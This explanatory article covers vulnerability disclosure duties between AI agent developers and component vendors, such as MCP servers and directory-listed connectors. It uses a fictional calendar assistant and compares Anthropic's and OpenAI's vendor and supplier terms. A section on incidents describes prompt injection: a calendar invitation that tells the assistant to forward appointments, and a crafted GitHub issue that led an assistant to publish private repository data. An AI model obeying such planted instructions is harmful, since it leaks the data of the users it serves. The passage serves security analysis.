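# Vulnerability disclosure agreements between AI developers and the vendors of agent components

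## How a vulnerability report reaches the maker of a component

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure means reporting a security flaw privately to whoever can repair it, and agreeing on or announcing when the public will be told. This is more complicated for an AI agent, a system in which a language model uses software tools to carry out tasks, because several companies and volunteers usually supply its components. These include the model, the framework that runs it, tool servers, plugins and hosted services. Disclosure agreements between the company that builds the agent (the AI developer) and those who make its components (the component vendors) set out who must tell whom about a flaw, through which channel, and how fast the vendor must respond. Some of these agreements are contracts, but the term also loosely covers published policies, listing rules and legal duties that one side never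 negotiated.

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has been a coordinator since 1988, a third party that helps the person who found a flaw (the finder) reach the vendor and agree on timing. *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) defines a vulnerability as any set of conditions or behaviours that lets someone break a security policy, written or unwritten, so both coding errors and bad design choices can count. Disclosure continues as long as anyone who knows about the flaw still has something to do about it or someone else to tell.

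### Five parts and their makers

Marlo is a fictional assistant that manages office workers' calendars. Brackwell, the AI developer, sells Marlo and wrote its desktop application. Orrin Labs supplies the language model and runs it on its own machines. Tessel, a small company, maintains the agent framework, the code that passes messages between the model and everything else. Dayhold, a hosted calendar service, stores the appointments. The framework connects to Dayhold through calbridge, a small open-source program that a volunteer named Ines maintains in her spare time. Brackwell includes a copy of calbridge in Marlo's installer, and several other companies do the same with their products. None of those other companies has ever written to Ines.

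Calbridge is an MCP server. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, is an open standard that AI applications use to request data or actions from outside tools. McCaffrey (2026), in *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure*, describes it as the standard method for connecting agents to such tools. When a user asks Marlo about Thursday, the application passes the question to the model, the model requests Thursday's entries, the framework turns the request into an MCP message, and calbridge fetches the entries from Dayhold and sends them back through the framework to the model. The travel assistant in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), a guide from the US National Security Agency, works in much the same way. The agency also warns that many popular MCP servers no longer have active maintainers, though calbridge's maintainer, Ines, still answers her mail.

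### From discovery to the last update

On 1 March a finder testing Marlo notices that calbridge saves attachments from invitations under the file name the sender chose. If the name includes steps to another directory, calbridge saves the file outside the intended folder, so a stranger who sends an invitation can overwrite other files on the user's computer.

The finder now needs a contact. The symptom appeared in Brackwell's product, but the fault is in Ines's code, and her repository gives no security address. People often get stuck here. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that many researchers did not know which channels existed; developers often run two or three addresses for different kinds of report. The Model Context Protocol project accepts private reports through GitHub, the code-hosting site, for its specification and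 every official software development kit (SDK), and one of its interest groups helps reporters find the right maintainer. Under the project's *Security Policy*, the repository for its example servers takes no vulnerability reports. Calbridge is an independent project, so it has only whatever reporting channels Ines set up. The finder takes ten days to trace the code to her.

On 11 March the finder sends her a private report with steps to reproduce the fault. If she did not reply, the finder would next notify Brackwell or a coordinator such as CERT/CC. She acknowledges the report on 14 March and spends the following week on triage, in which she reproduces the fault, works out which versions contain it, judges its severity and decides what other work it should displace.

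Severity is usually expressed as a CVSS score from 0 to 10, which depends on how an attacker gets in and what the attack damages. GitHub's *CVE-2026-25536* (2026) gives a score of 7.1 to a flaw in the official MCP SDK for TypeScript that could send one client's data to another. The attack is simple, works over a network, and exposes a lot of data while altering little. It requires only a low-privilege account and no action by the victim.

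Triage of the calbridge flaw ends on 21 March. The repair takes until 20 April, when Ines releases a fixed version after the finder has confirmed that it works. Until then, she and the finder keep the flaw secret, a period called the embargo. With the release she publishes an advisory, a notice that lists the affected versions, the danger and the version to install. A good advisory helps readers check their own systems. For example, in GitHub's *GHSA-345P-7CG4-V4C7* (2026), which accompanies the TypeScript record, the maintainers distinguish two mistakes in how a deployment might reuse server objects and warn that a reader may have made either or both.

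The flaw also needs a CVE identifier, a public catalogue number that ensures everyone means the same flaw. Only organisations authorised by the CVE Program, known as CVE Numbering Authorities, can assign one. Many large vendors have this authority, as does GitHub. Ines does not, so she asks GitHub to assign the identifier. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) require an authority to publish the full record within 72 hours of making the number public, and recommend doing so within 24.

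Brackwell reads the advisory on 20 April, at the same time as any attacker who follows such notices. Ines could have warned Brackwell under embargo, but an open-source maintainer has no customer list. Large firms also struggle to work out which products contain a given flaw. At a July forum held by the CVE Program (2026), Aubrey Olandt of Red Hat blamed inconsistent names and incomplete identifiers. Brackwell tests the new calbridge and ships an updated Marlo on 4 May. The update needs no CVE number of its own because the CVE Program does not treat updating a dependency as a new vulnerability, but Brackwell's notice should cite the number for calbridge. The last user installs the update on 25 May, 85 days after discovery. If the fault had been in Dayhold's own servers, getting the fix to users might have taken an afternoon. CERT/CC finds that hosted services can often get a fix to most customers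 quickly, while installed software stays unfixed until somebody installs the update.

### What "fixed in 30 days" can mean

A response time target runs from one event to another, and both need naming.

| Target | Clock starts | Clock stops | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | Report reaches the vendor | A person replies | 3 days |
| Triage | Report reaches the vendor | Vendor confirms or rejects the flaw and rates it | 10 days |
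| Repair | Varies: discovery, report or end of triage | Vendor releases a fixed version | 50, 40 or 30 days |
| Publication | Report reaches the vendor | Advisory becomes public | 40 days |
| Downstream notice | Vendor confirms the flaw | Companies that build on the component hear of it | 30 days |
| Installation | Vendor releases a fixed version | Last user runs it | 35 days |

Suppose Ines had promised repairs within 30 days. The fix she released on 20 April would be twenty days late if the 30 days ran from discovery (due 31 March), ten days late if they ran from the report (due 10 April), and on time if they ran from the end of triage.

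The safest starting point for a disclosure deadline is the date the report arrives, since both sides can prove it, although this is hard on a vendor who receives a vague report and has to spend two weeks asking questions. Starting from discovery works poorly because the vendor cannot know the date and the finder may have sat on the flaw for months. If the deadline starts after triage, a vendor can postpone it by leaving reports unread. Honest vendors also fall behind on triage. Participants at the CVE Program forum described a surge of AI-generated reports, many of them duplicates or false positives, and Daniel Larson of the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned that overloaded suppliers may not manage to validate findings within disclosure timelines.

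The event that ends the period needs to be defined with the same care. Ines had "fixed" the flaw on 20 April, but some of Brackwell's customers remained exposed for another five weeks. It also matters whether the period is counted in business days or calendar days. OpenAI (2025) aims to acknowledge reports about its own products within three business days, so a report sent on a Friday evening may wait until Wednesday. The same policy sets no target for repair.

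### Who can enforce a deadline

Whether anyone can hold Ines to 30 days depends on where the obligation comes from. Brackwell's negotiated contract with Orrin Labs can set deadlines for notice and repair. Normally only those two companies can enforce it, by claiming damages or ending the contract. A Marlo customer who loses files usually cannot sue under it, and neither can the person who found the vulnerability.

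Standard terms are also a contract, but the parties don't negotiate them. To list a tool in a directory, the catalogue from which an AI developer's users switch on third-party tools, a vendor must accept the operator's terms. The operator enforces these terms, most quickly by removing the tool. Ines has never applied for a listing and has no obligations under any such terms.

Many finders publish a policy, typically that they will disclose a vulnerability publicly a fixed number of days after reporting it. The vendor has not agreed to this policy, and no court would order Ines to meet the finder's date, but she has a strong reason to hurry because the finder can publish anyway. If the finder publishes early, in most cases she can do nothing except complain in public.

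Unlike an agreement, a law applies to people who never consented to it. Regulators and courts enforce it against anyone it covers, such as the manufacturers that have reporting duties under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act.

The remaining source is membership of a coordinating group, whose members accept its rules in return for standing or early information. The group enforces the rules, ultimately by expulsion. The CVE Program works this way with its numbering authorities. When a supplier with that status learns of a flaw in a component its product builds on, it must notify the component's supplier if that supplier is also a numbering authority. For a maintainer who is not one, like Ines, the rules only recommend a good-faith attempt. The program's board may revoke the status of a member that breaks the rules seriously or repeatedly. The program does not require a particular disclosure policy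 or set a deadline for repairs.

Ines has signed no contract, accepted no listing terms and joined no group, and her licence, like most open-source licences, disclaims any warranty. Brackwell therefore has no promise that calbridge will be repaired, though it may have promised its own customers a repaired Marlo by a certain date. If Ines stops replying, Brackwell must write the patch itself or remove the component.

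Two international standards describe good practice for handling vulnerability reports, but they bind a vendor only where a contract or a law adopts them. ISO/IEC 29147 (ISO/IEC, 2018) covers receiving reports and publishing remedies, for vendors who choose to practise disclosure. ISO/IEC 30111 (ISO/IEC, 2019), also addressed to vendors, covers the steps in between, processing a report and remedying the flaw. An ISO/IEC working draft of the next edition of 30111 would apply to anyone involved in handling vulnerabilities, a description broad enough to include coordinators.

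### One flaw, many vendors

Calbridge needed one fix, which others then had to adopt. CERT/CC's *Multiparty CVD* calls this a vertical supply chain, and notes that each extra step between the person who fixes the code and the person who runs it makes the fix less likely to arrive in time, or at all. In a horizontal supply chain, several products independently contain the same mistake, and each vendor must write its own fix. If Ines had copied her attachment code from a popular tutorial, dozens of other MCP servers might have the same flaw, and the finder would need a contact for each one.

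Flaws in a protocol's specification or reference code are worse still, because vendors test their products for compatibility with them and copy the flaws. CERT/CC still counts a set of flaws from 2002 in SNMP, a protocol for managing network equipment, among the most complex cases it has coordinated. In another case, it identified more than 23,000 Android apps that mishandled encrypted connections, and dealt with thousands of vendors. It attributes that case partly to developers repeating the same errors.

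CERT/CC's *Communication Topology* gives the number of pairs among N participants as (N² − N)/2, so five parties have 10 pairs to keep informed and ten parties have 45. Routing messages through a coordinator or a shared channel removes most of that burden but does less to protect secrecy. The chance that an embargo fails rises sharply as parties join, and CERT/CC suggests considering a shorter embargo for large cases, although these also tend to take longer to fix. A coordinator can hardly be fair to everyone, because it is almost certain to miss some downstream vendor or to make vendors who are ready wait for those who are not.

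Householder (2022), in *Designing Vultron*, argues that cases involving several vendors are now too common to treat the single-vendor case as the norm. His proposed protocol tracks the state of the report, the embargo and the case separately for each participant. This separation is useful because a vendor can acknowledge a report without accepting its embargo. An agreement that sets only an acknowledgement time therefore does not settle whether the parties must keep the vulnerability secret.

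The Model Context Protocol (MCP) project has a limited form of joint handling for vulnerabilities in its own SDKs. Maintainers who receive a report check whether the other official SDKs share the flaw, and the project aims to release the fixes and advisories together. The arrangement does not cover independent servers such as calbridge.

### Incidents, and flaws with no fixed version

Nobody has attacked Marlo so far. A vulnerability is a condition that makes harm possible, while a security incident is actual or suspected unauthorized access to systems or data. A contract that requires notice only of incidents would therefore not have required any notice on 11 March. Suppose that on 2 April Brackwell's logs showed a stranger planting a file on a customer's laptop through calbridge. Brackwell would then have an incident as well as a vulnerability, and would probably have to tell the customer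 and perhaps a regulator while Ines was still writing her repair. An attack could also shorten the embargo, because CERT/CC regards evidence of exploitation as a strong reason to speed up disclosure.

The calbridge flaw is an ordinary one, with one faulty program and one corrected version. Prompt injection, in which hostile instructions are hidden in content that an agent reads, is harder to attribute to a single program. An invitation's notes might tell the assistant to forward the week's appointments to an outside address. Marlo might do so, because the model receives both the user's request and the invitation as text and does not reliably distinguish them. Red Hat describes a May 2025 demonstration that used GitHub's MCP server. The attacker posts a crafted issue, a kind of bug report, in a public repository. When a user asks an assistant to check open issues, the assistant treats the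 planted text as a command, collects data from the user's private repository and publishes it.

It is unclear whom a finder should tell about the invitation. Calbridge delivered it as sent, and Dayhold stored it like any other. Orrin's model followed instructions, as its makers trained it to do. Tessel's framework did not mark the text as untrusted, and Brackwell allowed an assistant that reads strangers' messages to send messages too. All five could reduce the danger, but probably none could end it with a new release. CERT/CC had the same problem with classifiers trained by gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks. Crafted inputs can mislead all such classifiers, and CERT/CC had no vendor to contact about it.

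A CVE record must identify a product and should identify its fixed versions, so the format fits calbridge much better than the invitation. The CVE Program forbids its numbering authorities to refuse a number merely because a product uses AI. It also advises them, in most cases, not to count a bypass of "inherently imperfect detection" as a vulnerability, a description that fits many filters against prompt injection. OpenAI's CVE policy excludes jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safety rules) and other model behaviour, and the company generally does not reserve numbers for faults on its own servers.

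NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues for this division. It reasons that CVE numbers exist to track discrete, fixable weaknesses, and that all models are susceptible to hostile prompts, so the number belongs to the application or framework that failed to limit access or filter input. NVIDIA allows one possible exception, for models deliberately poisoned in training. A CVE Program working group leaned toward the same view in a draft playbook that the CVE Board (2025) discussed that October.

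The argument holds when an application has a specific mistake to correct. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, lists a prompt-injection flaw in the GitLab development platform with its own record and three fixed versions, 17.6.5, 17.7.4 and 17.8.2. The argument is weaker if Orrin Labs releases a model that follows planted instructions more readily than the previous one. Brackwell would want to know before switching Marlo to the new model, but the change is unlikely to get a CVE record, and Orrin's duty to warn Brackwell depends on how their contract defines a vulnerability.

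## Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms for third-party tools

Few makers of agent tools negotiate a contract like the one Brackwell has with Orrin Labs. To reach users of the large assistants, most accept standard terms that the AI developer wrote and can change. Anthropic, which makes Claude, publishes Software Directory Terms and a longer Software Directory Policy. It applies its terms as written, with rare exceptions for strategic partners. OpenAI's counterpart for ChatGPT is its *App Developer Terms* (2025).

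Ines probably could not list calbridge in either directory, because it connects to Dayhold, which she does not control. Anthropic's policy generally requires vendors to own or control any service their tool connects to, and OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* rule out unofficial connectors to other companies' services. Dayhold would qualify. Suppose Dayhold runs a copy of calbridge on its own servers as an official connector and lists it in both directories. The attachment fault now lets a stranger's invitation overwrite Dayhold's files on those servers. The finder reports the fault to Dayhold on 11 March, and Dayhold confirms it on 21 March. Both sets of terms bind Dayhold but not Ines, who wrote the code.

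### Anthropic: a duty to receive reports

Anthropic's terms require vendors with tools in the directory to keep a channel open for anyone, including Anthropic, to report vulnerabilities, and to investigate those reports "with a reasonable standard of care". A monitored mailbox or a web form would presumably be enough. The requirement is modest but useful in cases like Ines's, where the repository gave the finder no security address.

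The clause requires only an investigation, so Dayhold could look into the report carefully, conclude that the fault is real, and comply without repairing anything. The duty to repair comes from the policy, which the terms require vendors to follow. It requires vendors to maintain their software and "address issues within reasonable timeframes", where "issues" covers a slow response or a broken button as well as a security flaw. Vendors must also provide verified contact information and support channels for users with product or security concerns. Under Anthropic's submission instructions, vendors also agree to "respond to security issues promptly". Neither phrase specifies a number of days.

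Most of the policy's safety and security section covers misuse and privacy. The few engineering rules come later. Remote servers that need a login must use OAuth 2.0, a standard method for granting access without sharing a password. Local servers, which run on the user's computer, must use "reasonably current versions of all dependencies". A vendor that bundled calbridge into a local tool would eventually have to adopt Ines's fixed version, but nobody would have to tell the vendor about it.

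Probably no one checks for the reporting mechanism in advance. Anthropic's review criteria cover tool names, descriptions, error messages and ownership of the underlying service, but not a channel for vulnerability reports. The seven policy acknowledgments that a vendor must make when submitting a connector do not include one either. The form does ask for a support contact, but a reviewer at Anthropic must approve any later change to it. Until then, a finder could be writing to someone who has left the vendor.

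Anthropic added the reporting clause during 2025. Under the first version of its MCP Directory Terms, vendors agreed to maintain security standards and cover claims arising from their servers, but the terms did not mention vulnerability reports. A later version added the reporting mechanism and permission for Anthropic to perform security testing. The current Software Directory Terms repeat the reporting sentence word for word and apply it to more kinds of software, including plugins and skills, which are folders of instructions that Claude can load for a task.

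Anthropic's policy has changed less. The 2025 version asked for a contact for users with "product concerns", and the present version adds security. Local servers now "must" have current dependencies, rather than "should". The 2025 version already included the "reasonable timeframes". Between May and August 2026, Anthropic revised the policy to ban advertising and loosen the ownership rule for plugins, but did not change the security wording.

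### OpenAI: a duty to send them

OpenAI's terms, which date from 17 December 2025 and remain the current version, put the main duty on the vendor instead. A vendor that discovers vulnerabilities or breaches related to its API, or to a request that ChatGPT has sent it, "must promptly contact us" and provide details. An API is the interface through which other programs use a service, and OpenAI's definition includes connections through an MCP server. The clause covers flaws that nobody has used as well as break-ins. If an attacker used the attachment fault on 2 April, Dayhold would have to tell OpenAI about the attack as well as the fault. Anthropic's directory terms have no equivalent requirement for flaws or break-ins.

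OpenAI does not require vendors to have a way to receive vulnerability reports from outsiders. Its guidelines call for contact details where end users can get help, but these may lead to a support agent who has never seen such a report. Vendors must also keep "reasonable and appropriate" security measures, which arguably include reading vulnerability reports, though a vendor could disagree.

It is also unclear whether Dayhold "discovered" the vulnerability, and so when its duty began, on 11 March, when it had only an email from a stranger, or on 21 March, when it knew the fault was real. A cautious vendor would write at once and correct itself later if the report proved false, but the wording also allows a vendor with hundreds of machine-generated reports to sort through to wait.

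The clause doesn't give an address, but a general provision elsewhere in the terms requires notices to go by email to OpenAI's legal department, with a copy to an office in San Francisco or Dublin. If that provision covers vulnerabilities, Dayhold's engineers have to send an urgent technical warning to the legal department.

Two other features of the contract make the duty harder to carry out. An app must not "pose a security vulnerability or threat" to users, OpenAI or anyone else, so a vendor that reports a flaw is also admitting that it has broken the terms. OpenAI may suspend an app at once for a material breach, or if it decides that the app exposes people to harm. A sensible operator would not punish a vendor for reporting a flaw, and OpenAI may never have done so. But the terms do not guarantee time for repairs to a vendor that reports promptly, which could discourage a small company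 that depends on its listing from reporting.

The second difficulty is secrecy. Suppose the finder shares the details only after Dayhold agrees to an embargo until 20 April. Dayhold must still give OpenAI the details promptly, because the clause makes no exception for embargoes. The clause also doesn't limit what OpenAI may do with the information. Dayhold could avoid the conflict by telling the finder at the start that OpenAI must be told too, but many vendors will not have read the clause closely enough to think of this.

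OpenAI's terms take effect when somebody creates an app, including a private connector that never appears in a directory, while Anthropic's take effect only when something is submitted to a directory. Under OpenAI's *Service Terms*, they also cover outside services attached to a GPT, a customised version of ChatGPT. However, OpenAI's duty about vulnerabilities "related to your API" seems not to cover plugins that contain only skills, which OpenAI accepts, because these may have no API. Anthropic's terms expressly name skill folders.

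### The messages that stay optional

Under its two contracts, Dayhold must tell OpenAI about the flaw in its one server but may let Anthropic find out with everyone else on 20 April. The table applies both sets of terms and their supporting rules to the other messages that someone might want.

| Message | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Finder reports the flaw to Dayhold | Optional, but Dayhold must be able to receive it | Optional |
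| Dayhold answers the finder | Arguably mandatory, through the promise to respond promptly | Optional |
| Dayhold tells the AI developer about the flaw | Optional | Mandatory, "promptly" |
| Dayhold tells the AI developer about an attack | Optional | Mandatory, "promptly" |
| Dayhold tells Ines, whose code has the fault | Optional | Optional |
| AI developer tells Dayhold about a flaw it knows of | Optional | Optional |
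| Dayhold or the AI developer tells users | Optional | Optional |

A data protection law might still require some of these messages, particularly after an attack. The contracts themselves do not.

The gap between the AI developer and the vendor is the most surprising, because the AI developer is quite likely to learn of a vulnerability first. Anthropic and OpenAI both reserve the right to test listed tools at any time. Anthropic's terms mention security vulnerabilities as a purpose of the testing. OpenAI may test for compliance with its terms, which forbid vulnerabilities, so the result is much the same. This permission matters legally because probing another company's server without consent is a crime in many countries. Neither company promises to test or to tell the vendor what it finds, and neither extends the permission to independent finders, even though Anthropic requires vendors to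 accept their reports.

Outsiders may also report a flaw to the AI developer first. Anthropic's documentation for connectors directs vulnerability reports to Anthropic's own disclosure program. If a finder follows that advice on 11 March, Dayhold learns of the flaw only if Anthropic forwards the report. Anthropic very probably would, and the clause about receiving reports "from Anthropic" shows that its drafters expected this, but that expectation doesn't set a deadline for telling Dayhold. OpenAI reviews users' reports of harmful or misleading plugins and may investigate them, according to its *Remote MCP server review requirements*. A vendor whose plugin is rejected or removed because of its server receives feedback on the failed checks, so the vendor of a live plugin may get the explanation at the same time as the removal.

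Flaws of this kind can involve several parties. ChatGPT's first plugins appeared in March 2023 as an experiment, and researchers at Salt Security later found vulnerabilities in the system. TechTarget's *Researchers warn devs of vulnerabilities in ChatGPT plugins* reports that OpenAI and two outside providers had to make fixes. Under today's terms, the outside providers would have to tell OpenAI about flaws they discovered in their own services, but OpenAI would not have to tell them about a flaw on its side that exposed their users.

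OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026) lists notifying the administrators of affected business customers among the steps OpenAI can take when it suspects that an app is malicious or breaks its policies. This would include an honest app with a dangerous bug, because the bug itself breaks the terms. But the paper doesn't commit OpenAI to this step, and only business customers have such administrators, so somebody using Dayhold's connector from a personal account might never hear that a stranger could have overwritten the files behind it.

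### Removal from the directory

The AI developers reserve the power to remove tools instead of setting deadlines. Anthropic may remove any software from its directories at any time and for any reason, and lists security concerns as one example. It owes the vendor nothing if it does, and its terms provide no appeal. OpenAI reserves an equally broad right and may remove tools without notice, but it offers an appeal.

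Removing a connector is faster than waiting for a repair. In the original calbridge timeline, thirty days passed between the end of triage and the fixed version. An operator that removed the connector on the first of those days would have kept new users away from the flaw for the whole period, whatever the vendor did. OpenAI can also protect existing users. Its whitepaper describes a switch that disables an app immediately and a form of removal that prevents further use.

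Delisting a connector accomplishes less at Anthropic, which tells users that anyone with a connector's address can add it by hand, whether or not it is in the directory. The directory terms provide for removing or hiding a listing but do not mention people who have already connected. Anthropic's "Verified" label does not help much either. It means that reviewers have tested the tools for quality and compatibility, and the company warns that it is not a security audit.

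A more basic problem is that an operator can only remove a tool it knows to be dangerous. Anthropic's terms don't require the vendor to tell the operator about a flaw. OpenAI's terms do, but they also give the vendor a reason to delay. Removal also means that people who rely on Dayhold's connector lose their calendar, possibly without an explanation, and an operator will hesitate to do that over a moderate flaw in a popular tool. The terms offer no fixed intermediate step, such as a warning with a date, though OpenAI's whitepaper mentions limiting an app's functions as one option.

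### Why there is no number

Neither text sets a specific deadline for acknowledging, reporting or repairing a vulnerability. There is a fair case for this, since the same terms have to cover large software companies and two-person startups, and both trivial faults and ones that let strangers overwrite files. Vendors cannot negotiate the terms, so a strict deadline would drive out those who could not meet it. Removing a tool also protects users sooner than any repair deadline would.

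The number of small vendors is easy to exaggerate, at least for Anthropic. DirJournal (2026) counted 369 connectors in Claude's directory on 19 June, including Adobe, Asana and Atlassian. The total has probably grown, because Anthropic lists a new connector by default once it passes an automatic scan, but many of these vendors are established companies that could meet a deadline.

A better reason for caution is that vendors do not always control when a repair reaches users, though they mostly do for hosted connectors. Dayhold can correct its server in an afternoon, and users of both assistants get the fix as soon as it is running. OpenAI scans hosted servers daily for changes to their tool descriptions and keeps the old description in use until the new one passes, so Dayhold's repaired server would still have to accept requests in the old format. If the attachment tool were too dangerous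 to leave running, Dayhold could delete it and request an immediate scan, which would remove the tool from the plugin.

Fixes to files that users install take longer to reach them. When a vendor updates a listed plugin, Anthropic repeats its security scan and keeps serving the last published version if the new one fails or has to wait for a reviewer. If the update fixes a vulnerability, the directory distributes the vulnerable version in the meantime. OpenAI requires a new upload and review for a change to a plugin's bundled skills. It does not estimate how long reviews take and asks vendors not to request faster ones, with no stated exception for security fixes. A contract that gave vendors seven days to get a fix to users would also have to set a deadline for the reviewers.

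One argument against leaving out the numbers is that a breach becomes hard to prove. If Dayhold takes forty days, until 20 April, to correct a server it could have corrected in an afternoon, the delay might be unreasonable, but nobody can point to a date on which Dayhold broke its promise. Neither contract refers to a standard such as ISO/IEC 30111 for what careful handling involves, though both could have. In practice, the argument over what was reasonable will start after somebody has been hurt. The vendor's exposure is then considerable, because both contracts make it cover claims against the AI developer that arise from its tool. OpenAI caps its own liability under the terms at $100 but sets no such cap for the vendor.

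Some breaches can be shown before any harm occurs. A vendor with no reporting channel is plainly in breach of Anthropic's terms, and under OpenAI's a serious flaw is a breach from the start. But no one can show that a vendor was late. The AI developer may not mind this much, since it can remove a tool without proving anything. It is worse for the finder, who has no deadline to hold the vendor to, and for the business customer trying to judge how long a known flaw might stay open. Vendors are also worse off, because they cannot tell how long they can delay before losing their listing.

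The case for numeric deadlines is also stronger because the terms are not negotiated. Anthropic can change its terms at any time without notice, and treats a vendor that keeps its listing as having accepted them. Material changes to OpenAI's terms take effect 15 days after posting. Either company could therefore introduce a deadline within about two weeks without asking anyone, much as Atlassian sets repair deadlines for the apps in its marketplace. A repair deadline would have to allow for severity and review queues, but a deadline for answering the finder or passing a confirmed flaw to the AI developer would need very few allowances, since even a one-person project can send an email within a week.

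## OpenAI's security terms for its suppliers

OpenAI's *Supplier Security Measures* (2025) sets deadlines in hours and days for any company that provides OpenAI with goods, services or software, and its terms become part of that company's contract. The text is dated 23 June 2025, and OpenAI had not changed it a year later. The terms bind a component vendor only if OpenAI buys from it, as it might from a company that runs a search index or executes code for OpenAI. The lighter terms for app developers apply to a vendor that only lists a tool in ChatGPT's directory.

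If Dayhold, the calendar company, also sold OpenAI a hosted calendar for OpenAI's staff, it would hold "OpenAI Data", meaning any information a supplier receives or collects from OpenAI or on OpenAI's behalf. Several of the duties apply only when such data is at risk.

### Deadlines for attacks, flaws and repairs

If Dayhold learns that somebody may have broken into OpenAI's calendars, it must notify OpenAI in writing without undue delay, and within 48 hours of becoming aware, but the notice need not be complete. The 48-hour limit predates the current text of the measures. A data processing addendum for suppliers that handle OpenAI's data (OpenAI, 2023) sets the same limit for data breaches and gives the address of a dedicated security mailbox.

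The measures set no fixed deadline for reporting a vulnerability that nobody has exploited. Dayhold must "promptly notify" OpenAI if the flaw could compromise its software, its service or OpenAI's data. Because the clause refers to "any" vulnerability, a supplier would have a weak argument that it covers only flaws in parts bought from others, even though it appears in a section on supply-chain risk.

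OpenAI's Supplier Code of Conduct is stricter. The version that OpenAI (2026) issued on 15 October requires written notice within 48 hours of any actual or suspected security incident, and its examples include "material vulnerabilities". The word "suspected" suggests that the 48 hours might begin when a supplier receives an unverified email from a stranger, which would make the deadline very short. However, the code doesn't define "material", so Dayhold could spend a week deciding whether a flaw qualifies. The code supplements a supplier's contractual obligations without replacing them, so whether missing the deadline breaks the contract depends on how each agreement refers to the code. OpenAI can still stop buying from a supplier that ignores it.

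The repair deadline appears under penetration testing, in which a supplier hires outsiders to attack its systems and report the weaknesses they find. Suppliers of hosted or online services must arrange such tests every year. If a critical or high-severity flaw affects OpenAI Data, they have 60 days from its discovery to repair it. Otherwise, they must promptly tell OpenAI about "compensating controls and residual risk". A compensating control is a substitute protection, such as switching off attachments until the code that handles them is repaired.

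Because of where the clause sits, the 60 days may not apply to a flaw reported by an outside finder. The wording refers to vulnerabilities in general, which suggests that they do. But OpenAI's *Professional services security measures* (2026), written for consultants and similar subcontractors, sets out the same repair deadlines twice, once for vulnerabilities in general and once for the findings of penetration tests. This suggests that the general deadlines were not meant to cover test findings. If the 60 days do not apply, Dayhold need only repair the flaw promptly, within its own risk-based time limits.

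A supplier can leave a flaw open beyond 60 days and still comply if it reports its substitute protections and the remaining risk, and no second deadline follows. This is defensible, since a rushed change to a calendar system could destroy appointments, and once OpenAI knows about the risk it can move its data elsewhere. The start date may cause more arguments, because the measures don't specify whether "discovery" is the day a tester notices the flaw or the day the tester delivers the report, which might be three weeks later. They do help with proof, because suppliers must keep the results of security tests on their code for at least 12 months and show them to OpenAI on request.

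### Software that OpenAI runs itself

These deadlines suit a hosted service better than a component that OpenAI installs. The measures define a security incident as one within the systems of the supplier or its subprocessors, the companies that handle data for it. If Dayhold sold OpenAI a program like calbridge and OpenAI ran it on its own servers, an attack there would not count, even if Dayhold noticed it first. The 60-day clause would not apply either, because Dayhold would not be hosting anything. Dayhold would still have to give prompt notice of the vulnerability. The only deadline in hours would come from the code of conduct, which would probably require notice of the attack within 48 hours, since its examples include "compromised models or systems".

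The measures also do little to help outsiders who find vulnerabilities. Suppliers must scan for vulnerabilities and subscribe to a service that announces new ones, but unlike vendors in Anthropic's directory, they need not publish an address for reports. The terms also require notice only to OpenAI. If OpenAI's engineers find a flaw in Dayhold's service, the terms do not require them to tell Dayhold.

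### A flaw two companies away

OpenAI requires each supplier to have a written agreement with every subcontractor, subprocessor and critical sub-supplier that has access to OpenAI's data or supports the service, with safeguards "at least as stringent" as those in the measures. The supplier must assess these companies before hiring them and regularly afterwards. It must also name every critical sub-supplier, its country of origin and any key dependency if OpenAI asks. Under the 2023 addendum, the supplier remains fully liable for what its subprocessors do with OpenAI's data, so OpenAI can claim against Dayhold instead of the subprocessor.

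Suppose Dayhold pays Pellworth, another fictional company, to store attachments under a contract that copies OpenAI's measures word for word. On 1 June a Pellworth engineer finds a high-severity flaw that lets one customer open another's files.

| Date | Event | Days since discovery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June | Pellworth finds the flaw | 0 |
| 8 June | Pellworth confirms it and tells Dayhold | 7 |
| 13 June | Dayhold establishes that OpenAI's files are exposed and tells OpenAI | 12 |
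| 31 July | Pellworth's 60 days for repair end | 60 |
| 7 August | Dayhold's 60 days end, if they began when Pellworth told it | 67 |

Pellworth and Dayhold could each argue that they had acted promptly, yet OpenAI spent 12 days unaware that its files were exposed. The delay builds up because each company's time to report starts only when it learns of the problem. Dayhold may demand faster notice from Pellworth than OpenAI demands from Dayhold, but it doesn't have to. If both companies gave notice within the 48 hours set in the code of conduct, OpenAI would know by 5 June.

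An attack on Pellworth would have the same effect on a smaller scale. Pellworth could take 48 hours to tell Dayhold, and Dayhold could take another 48 to tell OpenAI. With one more company in the chain, the total could reach six days without anyone missing a deadline. OpenAI could largely prevent this by requiring sub-suppliers to notify it at the same time as their own customers.

The terms fit open-source components badly. If Dayhold uses calbridge, Ines arguably supports the service, and the terms, read literally, would require her to sign an agreement that includes audits, background checks and 48-hour notices. She would have no reason to sign. Dayhold will more likely treat calbridge as part of its own software, which it must scan for vulnerable dependencies before release. That is workable, but news of a flaw would then reach OpenAI from Ines only if Dayhold notices her advisory.

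The 2023 addendum could also slow a warning in the other direction. It forbids a supplier to tell anyone but OpenAI about a data breach without OpenAI's written consent. The only exceptions are law enforcement, where the law requires it, and other customers whose own information is involved, so the maker of the faulty component is not covered. If attackers reached OpenAI's calendars through calbridge, Dayhold could probably send Ines a bug report, but it would need permission to add the fact most likely to make her hurry, which is that attackers had already used the bug.

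### Audits and costs

OpenAI or its auditor may inspect a supplier's relevant records and facilities, on reasonable notice, during the contract and for a year afterwards. The supplier must also pay for an independent audit every year against a recognised security standard. After a data breach, the addendum requires the supplier to investigate the cause and give OpenAI a written report with a plan to correct what it finds. An inspection might reveal that Dayhold's engineers logged a flaw in March but didn't tell OpenAI until June. The discovery would probably come long after the warning could have helped, though the prospect of inspection may make suppliers more careful. These measures give OpenAI no express right to inspect Pellworth, so it would have to rely on whatever Dayhold's own contract allows.

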